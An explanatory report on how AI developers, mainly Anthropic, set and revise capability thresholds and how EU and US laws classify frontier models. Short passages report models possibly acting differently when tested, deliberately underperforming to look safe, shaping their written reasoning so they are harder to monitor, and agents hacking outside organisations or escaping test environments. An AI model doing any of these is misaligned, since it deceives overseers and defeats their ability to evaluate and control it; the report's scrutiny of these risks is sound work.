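Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold increase in what the policy calls effective scale. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so a developer that has doubled its rate of progress would achieve an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice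 as much progress.

It is hard to determine what caused an acceleration in AI progress. *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that when the model improved faster than the earlier trend, Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by human researchers. In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the threshold either, because it saw no sustained doubling due to AI and the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had findings consistent with that.

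By November the answer had become much less clear. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pieced together the changes from Anthropic's system card and from its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. The amended prospectus also stated that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold.
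- On 9 November, it judged in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about a trend. The policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. This makes sense for a threshold about speed, since a measured trend covers only research that has already happened. The threatened tier for American species also depends on what is expected to happen.

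Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the private version, and found that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from passing on forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision depends on.

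Mowshowitz objects strongly to the system card's conclusion. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. When estimates are this uncertain and this close to the cut-off, the classification depends more on the default for unclear cases than on the calculation. Under the standard it used for Opus 4's biological abilities, Anthropic would have had to treat Mythos 5.2 as past the threshold, because it could not clearly rule that out.

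Once the threshold is met, heavily redacted reports on the models concerned must undergo external review. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for security threats, including threats from its own staff and models. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

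On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it, so pausing, its strongest control, doesn't depend on a threshold.

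### What the tests can miss

Once every recent model passes a test, the test no longer helps to classify the next one. The virology test with images is close to that point. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58, all more than twice the experts' average. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped ranks, so the remaining differences may reflect the software more than the models. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of political influence campaigns, in which a version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for a higher tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as its targets.

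Other errors make a model look less capable than it is. Its score depends on how testers prompt it, how many attempts it gets and what tools it can use. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But someone may discover a better technique after release, making the model more capable than it was when the developer classified it.

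To deal with this, Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In the same 2024 review, the company conceded that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams still reported significant operational problems that came from the software around the model and not necessarily from the model itself. Better software might therefore raise the scores without any change to the model.

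Safety training can also lower scores, because refusing to answer can look like not knowing. Anthropic therefore ran its red-teaming and CB-1 tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without that training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation of the company's work on misaligned models that this may be more common than the company believes. The problem is especially serious for rule-out evidence, because a model that deliberately did badly would produce the low score that testers take as a sign of safety. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately doing badly. However, the company also found the model unusually good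 at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Drugs and wild animals pose no equivalent problem. A squirrel may be hard to find, but it does not understand the purpose of a count and avoid traps for that reason.

### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fell under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

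Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and did not search systematically for unidentified risks. The lack of a numerical risk limit helps explain the difficulty over CB-2, because a developer that has not decided what probability of disaster is too high cannot work back to the test score that should trigger an upgrade.

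The study grades the companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A developer could score badly and still test its models carefully, or promise a great deal and not follow through. The criteria also assume that methods from older industries suit AI, which has no accident records from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, so a number for acceptable risk might be little more than a guess. This objection applies less to the 52 per cent figure, which counts only practices that at least one AI company had already adopted. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its score for Anthropic does not apply to the current version.

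## When can a model's tier, or the threshold itself, be lowered?

A developer that wants looser controls on a model can move it down a tier or raise the threshold so that the model no longer reaches it. AI developers write and apply their own thresholds, whereas the Fish and Wildlife Service cannot redefine "endangered" because an Act of Congress defines it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, with a log of changes, so outsiders can trace what it has loosened and when.

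### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* promised further tests of the model's weapons-related capabilities and said the company "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. The word "may" gives Anthropic discretion, so it could also keep the protections on a model it had cleared.

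The announcement set out no procedure for a removal. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which was then in force, a model could stay in the lower tier only if Anthropic showed that it was well below every threshold. A downgrade would presumably have needed the same evidence:

- a convincing account of the likeliest ways someone could misuse the model
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
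- a demonstration that people with an attacker's resources could not get much better results, even from a version without safety training
- an informal forecast of how far the results would improve before the next round of tests

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made the decision, as they do under the current policy. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model, but did not specifically promise to publish one when it relaxed safeguards on a model already in use.

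Anthropic's log of updates through May 2026 records no downgrade of Opus 4 or any other named model. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because the log doesn't record the original upgrade either. But in September 2026 the company was still treating its models as having the biological capability.

A downgrade may also come too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. When a developer clears an old model, most users may already have moved to a newer one, which needs the protections anyway.

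The current policy, version 3.4, makes these safeguards harder to relax. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for models past its first biological threshold, and may change the details only if the new measures are at least as robust. It generally reports noteworthy changes in its next Risk Report, so outsiders might not learn of a change for several months.

### Five reasons for looser controls

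The Red List separates changes in a species' condition from changes in what people know about it or how they classify it. Four of the five reasons for loosening controls on an AI model fit that distinction reasonably well.

| Reason | Red List equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | Genuine change | A developer retrains a model without the dangerous knowledge (hypothetical) |
| New tests corrected an earlier judgement | Non-genuine: new information or an earlier mistake | The option Anthropic kept open for Opus 4 |
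| Outside defences improved | Closest to a genuine change | DNA suppliers screen orders more reliably (hypothetical) |
| The developer rewrote the criteria | Non-genuine: revised criteria | Anthropic's threshold for autonomous models, 2024 |
| A competitor released something comparable | None | The footnote on rivals in Anthropic's version 2.2 |

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not count as a change that could lower its tier. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so the developer would have to remove the dangerous ability itself.

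Better outside defences reduce the danger a model poses without changing the model, much as patrols can make a species safer by stopping poachers. But a capability threshold describes what the model can do, so the model would still be past it after defences improved, and the developer would have to argue that weaker safeguards were now enough. Anthropic anticipated this argument in 2025 for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. It thought a stricter standard might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. But it saw no clear reason to expect defences to catch up with weapons that people with basic training could make.

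A competitor's release changes neither the model nor what anyone knows about it. Lowering the model's tier because of the release would be like moving a turtle species to a lower-risk category because other people were going to catch the turtles anyway. Loosening the controls may still be rational if they no longer prevent much harm, but a tier lowered for that reason would reflect competition instead of the model's hazard.

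Rewriting the criteria is the easiest of the five for a developer because it requires no new evidence about any model. It can also decide a case, as it did for marijuana when the test for medical use changed. Most of the loosening in Anthropic's record came from rewriting criteria.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and that the three extra days had improved the results.

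A three-day delay is trivial and the explanation is plausible, but doubling the interval went much further than the missed deadline required. A separate rule limited the effect, because a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power also triggered a full assessment. The longer interval therefore mattered mainly for models that had improved through better prompting, tools or fine-tuning.

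The same version removed a trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had chosen this threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threats. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests, because it had decided that the abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3.

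Version 2.0 was stricter in another respect, because it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Seven months later, Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4 and put the model in the higher tier, so it would be unfair to call the October 2024 revision simply a retreat.

The timing of the two 2025 revisions is harder to defend. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds do not group neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old commitment would have applied two months later, when Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. The company assessed whether that model needed stronger protections and concluded that it did not, but had not yet set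 out the ASL-4 safeguards in detail.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change also excluded all other state-compromised insiders, and any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating its safeguards than through theft.

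That is a reasonable account of the threat, but Anthropic made the change in the month the standard first applied to a model. In its log, Anthropic describes the revision as minor and doesn't indicate whether the company could have met the older wording. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published shortly before Opus 4 was announced, makes the general accusation in its title.

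### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of this structure on 24 February.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Interim measures, or restrictions on deployment and training | No general promise to pause |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No threshold at this level |
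| AI that doubles the rate of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, activity logs and alignment tests; stronger security only recommended |
| AI that helps expert teams develop new biological weapons | ASL-4 expected | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses; stronger security only recommended |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Left out |
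| Sabotage by AI in sensitive settings | No separate threshold | New threshold, with the risks described in Risk Reports |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but, as GovAI points out, weakened its promise of stronger ones later. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not explain why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, because passing the quick biology tests did not show that a model was dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but an uncertain result persuaded few people.

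The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

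These reasons support different changes. If tests cannot settle whether a model has passed a threshold, a developer has reason to change the tests or the default for unclear cases. That uncertainty alone does not justify weaker promises about what the developer will do once a model has clearly passed the threshold. The case for weaker promises depends on the third reason and on Anthropic's view that a careful developer that stops will fall behind careless ones.

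Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in an essay that GovAI summarises. He acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause whenever necessary to keep risks low. He also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and doubted that sufficient regulation was likely. GovAI replies that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

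### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's commitments already had an exception based on rivals' actions before 2026. GovAI traces it to the first policy, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version of the policy made the exception much broader.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. These terms were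 in a footnote, and many readers took the company's promise to pause as unconditional.

Version 3.0 reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin from strong promises that it could weaken if rivals were careless. Now it begins from weaker ones and strengthens them in three situations, which Anthropic lists in an appendix:

- It is clearly ahead, with a model past the AI research threshold and no competitor about to build one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
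- Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it has to.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost. Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a delay. Anthropic must have "clear evidence" of its lead in the first situation and "strong evidence" about all its relevant competitors in the second. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Since rivals keep much of their work secret, probably neither commitment to delay will take effect. Under the older footnote, uncertainty about rivals left the stronger safeguards in place.

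If Anthropic relies partly on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, and thinks the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Readers can then see that the argument is about competition, which they couldn't if Anthropic only reported a lower tier.

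A second protection, set out in the notes to the thresholds, is a fixed baseline. When Anthropic asks whether a model can replace rare weapons experts, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If it compared models with whatever was on the market, every new model would look like a small step beyond its rivals and might never cross the threshold. The fixed date stops a competitor's release from automatically lowering a model's tier.

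### Thresholds revised since the rewrite

In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the February wording, a model crossed it by significantly helping attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new wording requires a model that can substitute for a scarce specialist, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

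The revision therefore made the first half of the test harder to meet and the second half easier. Anthropic said it wanted the test to follow the threat more closely, and the new description is more precise. But the change to the first half has mattered more in practice. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have met the first half of the February test, but the model's weak strategic judgement and need for expert checking count heavily against its meeting the May version.

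The practical effect was probably small, because crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to apply its existing protections to more areas of biology, which it did anyway. But the public learns something different, and governments might react more strongly to an announcement that a model had crossed the threshold than to extra safeguards on a model that officially had not.

Anthropic has revised the AI research threshold more often:

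| Version | What it takes to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 (upper of two thresholds) | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, an increase of about 1,000 times in effective computing power |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
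| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI |

Anthropic based the figure of 1,000 on three estimates of yearly growth: 4.2 times for computing power, 2.8 times for the efficiency of algorithms, and 3 times for the effect of improvements made after initial training. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year, or about 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded down.

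Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the historical period and compared actual progress with an estimate of progress without AI. The July change addresses a problem with that comparison. Suppose effective scale grew ninefold a year before AI contributed much. A chip shortage would now cut growth to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Without AI, ninefold growth would take two years (3 × 3), so progress is twice as fast as it would have been. That could have crossed the April threshold. Under the July wording, growth would also have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

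Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not runaway progress. That is true, but the July wording also gives less warning. In the example, AI has already doubled the pace of research but the chip shortage is hiding it, so progress could speed up suddenly once chips became plentiful again.

The July wording took effect one week before 15 July, the date covered by METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low catastrophic risk on that date, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had therefore made the threshold harder to cross when its models were already close to it. However, Anthropic announced in November that it had met the harder version, so the revision delayed a crossing by a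 few months at most.

### The charge that standards move when they begin to bind

The best evidence for the charge comes from February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the written safety case it would have required. The company kept its sabotage reports as part of the new Risk Reports, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable before going ahead.

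GovAI researchers took a rather negative view of the rewrite at first, then became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it but use the exception for rivals, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because pausing would have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier, and using the exception would have rewarded it for claiming that its own contribution to risk was small.

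They also report another Anthropic argument, that the old policy discouraged honest classification. If crossing a threshold could stop a company's work, its leaders had a strong reason to decide that no model had crossed it. Lighter consequences should make them more candid. The November announcement fits this prediction, but securities law may have encouraged candour more than the lighter consequences did. According to Zinner, in the same amended prospectus Anthropic deleted an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued.

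The argument about honesty also has the awkward implication that a developer could make its classifications perfectly candid by attaching no consequences to them. GovAI accepts part of this objection. It thinks a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will attract less attention than a pause would have. It also complains that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. It worries that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

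Some of Anthropic's later changes increase outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external reviews, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in its public reports. But the July version also entitles fewer employees to read the full report, at least 200 people instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely.

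The policy's only rule against moving a standard because it has become inconvenient applies to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of safety goals, and not to the thresholds. It commits the company to try not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company met at least one goal almost three months early. By October 2026, it had built an automated system that it judged at least as good as its outside testers at finding ways round its biological safeguards.

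Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Outsiders have no right to advance notice or to comment, whereas a federal agency rewriting the rules for listing species must publish a proposal first. Anthropic's log usually gives a reason for each revision, but it does not show how earlier models would have been classified under the new wording. Red List analysts routinely correct earlier classifications in this way, so that a change of method does not look like a change in the species.

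Researchers at GovAI were less troubled than some critics when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because they had never expected the company to keep it. Nine months later, Eadicicco reported, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. This is evidence against the strongest criticism, that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would never be willing to stop. But the pause covers only general release, while the old promise also covered training. And because no rule required the pause, no rule determines what Anthropic must show before ending it.

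## What do AI laws say about classifying a model and contesting the result?

A developer can change its own thresholds with its board's approval, but not those set by law. The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York single out models mainly by how much computing was used to train them, which is a cruder test than the companies use. They leave the developer to judge what each model can do. The European Union's AI Act also has a formal procedure for disputing a model's classification.

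### The EU's "systemic risk" tier

The AI Act divides general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, into two tiers. All providers, the companies that supply these models in the EU, have duties concerning documentation and copyright. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

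A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, each a single calculation such as one multiplication (European Commission, *Article 51*, official online copy).

An EU regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 amended the Act, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but the National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. It also kept the 10^25 figure and the original procedure for contesting it.

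A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. If its provider then used another 2 × 10^24 operations on further training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the model would be presumed to have systemic risk. The further training counts because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of that model's lifecycle.

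A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the compute threshold, or after learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so a notification may be due before the model exists. The provider must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep checking whether the model will cross it.

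### Contesting the presumption

A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the upper tier has to argue this when it notifies the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the claim that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

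Under the guidelines, providers should support their arguments with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's design, size and training data. It will consider both how well the model performs and how far it exceeds the compute threshold. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must let the provider respond to a draft decision.

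A provider cannot get its model out of the tier by citing safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission considers the risk still present and in need of management. Anthropic's older policy took much the same approach.

A provider's duties apply from the moment its model meets the test and continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. In an American species listing, by contrast, the species normally goes without protection while officials decide. Because the duties continue during the dispute, the provider gains nothing by prolonging it. However, Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider with a good case could have to keep complying for a long time.

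Even after the Commission accepts its argument, a provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, a developer that won its case on a weak model would have to report later making that model much stronger.

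The main difficulty with the test is that it has no fixed level. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best in 2024 and well behind by late 2026. A provider notifying the Commission of such a model today could reasonably argue that the presumption of high-impact capabilities was wrong.

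A relative test keeps the upper tier small and lets officials concentrate on the newest risks. But a model can fall below the standard when competitors improve, even if it is as dangerous as before. For example, an AI that can help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so after a better one appears. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for new biological weapons avoids this problem.

The Act also has no explicit procedure for removing the classification from a model that was rightly classified but has since fallen behind newer models. A provider can contest the presumption only with its notification, and only providers whose models the Commission has designated have the right to request reassessment later. The Commission might still agree to reassess other models, but Article 52 does not require it to.

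### Designation, alerts and reassessment

The European Commission can put a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the upper tier if it concludes that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users. The Commission has also said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This power is therefore the main protection against small, efficient models that fall below the compute threshold.

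The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), at least 80 per cent of the members must come from the EU and associated countries, and none may have a conflict of interest with an AI provider. An alert needs a simple majority.

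The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the test for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to enforcement, but it does not have to designate the model. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider to help build a case, though the AI Office may refuse.

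The panel only needs "reason to suspect" a problem, a lower standard than the Commission must meet to designate a model. That is sensible for a warning, because independent experts will rarely have seen a developer's private test results. The majority requirement may be a greater obstacle, since a warning supported by 30 of the panel's 60 experts would be one vote short.

A designated provider takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. It must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and its request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission may then reassess the model. If it keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

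The six-month wait stops a provider from filing the same request every few weeks, but a provider that has released a newer model by then might see little point in applying. Reassessment also requires new reasons, which limits the errors it can correct. A new study showing that the model is less capable than the Commission thought should qualify, but a complaint that officials misread the original evidence probably would not. The provider would have to take that complaint to the EU's courts.

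The Commission can also designate a model whose provider did not give notice that it had crossed the compute threshold. The duties apply from the date the model crossed it, so staying silent does not delay the classification, and the provider may be fined.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or any ruling on a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption. The procedure is therefore untested, and it is unclear how much evidence is enough.

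### Moving the 10^25 threshold

The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can veto. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising the threshold would put many models below it at once, without requiring evidence about any individual model.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way to rebut the classification. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and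 the Commission had not committed to updating it.

If dozens of models are above the threshold and only a few are at the frontier, many providers could plausibly claim an exception that the Act presents as unusual. The Commission would have to judge each claim separately. Raising the threshold would save that work, but providers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to notify the Commission. Officials would then have to find any dangerous models in that range without notifications.

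The criteria for designation would matter more if that happened. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the threshold review as a priority for the year and put systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. That order seems unwise, because a higher compute threshold is safer once officials have a good way to catch the models it misses.

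### What the Code of Practice requires when something changes

Providers of models in the Act's upper tier have to manage systemic risk, but the Act gives little detail on how. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

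Signatories must write a safety framework with their own risk tiers, defined at least partly by what models can do. Signatories must also include at least one tier the model has not reached and leave a safety margin for error, which Anthropic has found hard to estimate.

When a signatory changes its framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. It must also check at least once a year that the framework is still adequate. It does not need the Office's permission for changes, even to loosen a threshold. But officials can question the full text, while the public sees only the company's redacted report.

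A separate document, the model report, explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update it if there is reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds, for example because users have found a way to make the model much more capable. If the signatory itself plans a change that would undermine the explanation, it must finish updating the report before making that change available. It must generally update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months.

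The Code also requires each provider to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its framework, so the AI Office can see whether the people who benefit from a release also check the decision.

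The EU still has no common definition of a dangerous capability. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers still partly set the criteria the Office uses to judge them, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would make companies' decisions easier to compare, but it would not stop a company from choosing a lenient threshold.

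### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

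Later that month the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

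The Act is unclear about whether it covers a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and companies are expected to give notification before then. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has duties early on, while one that keeps its strongest model for its own staff has a better argument that the Act does not apply, even though that model may be the most dangerous one it has.

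### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the total. The heaviest duties apply to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

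These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. In it, they must explain how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic's own policy does not allow this delay. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part.

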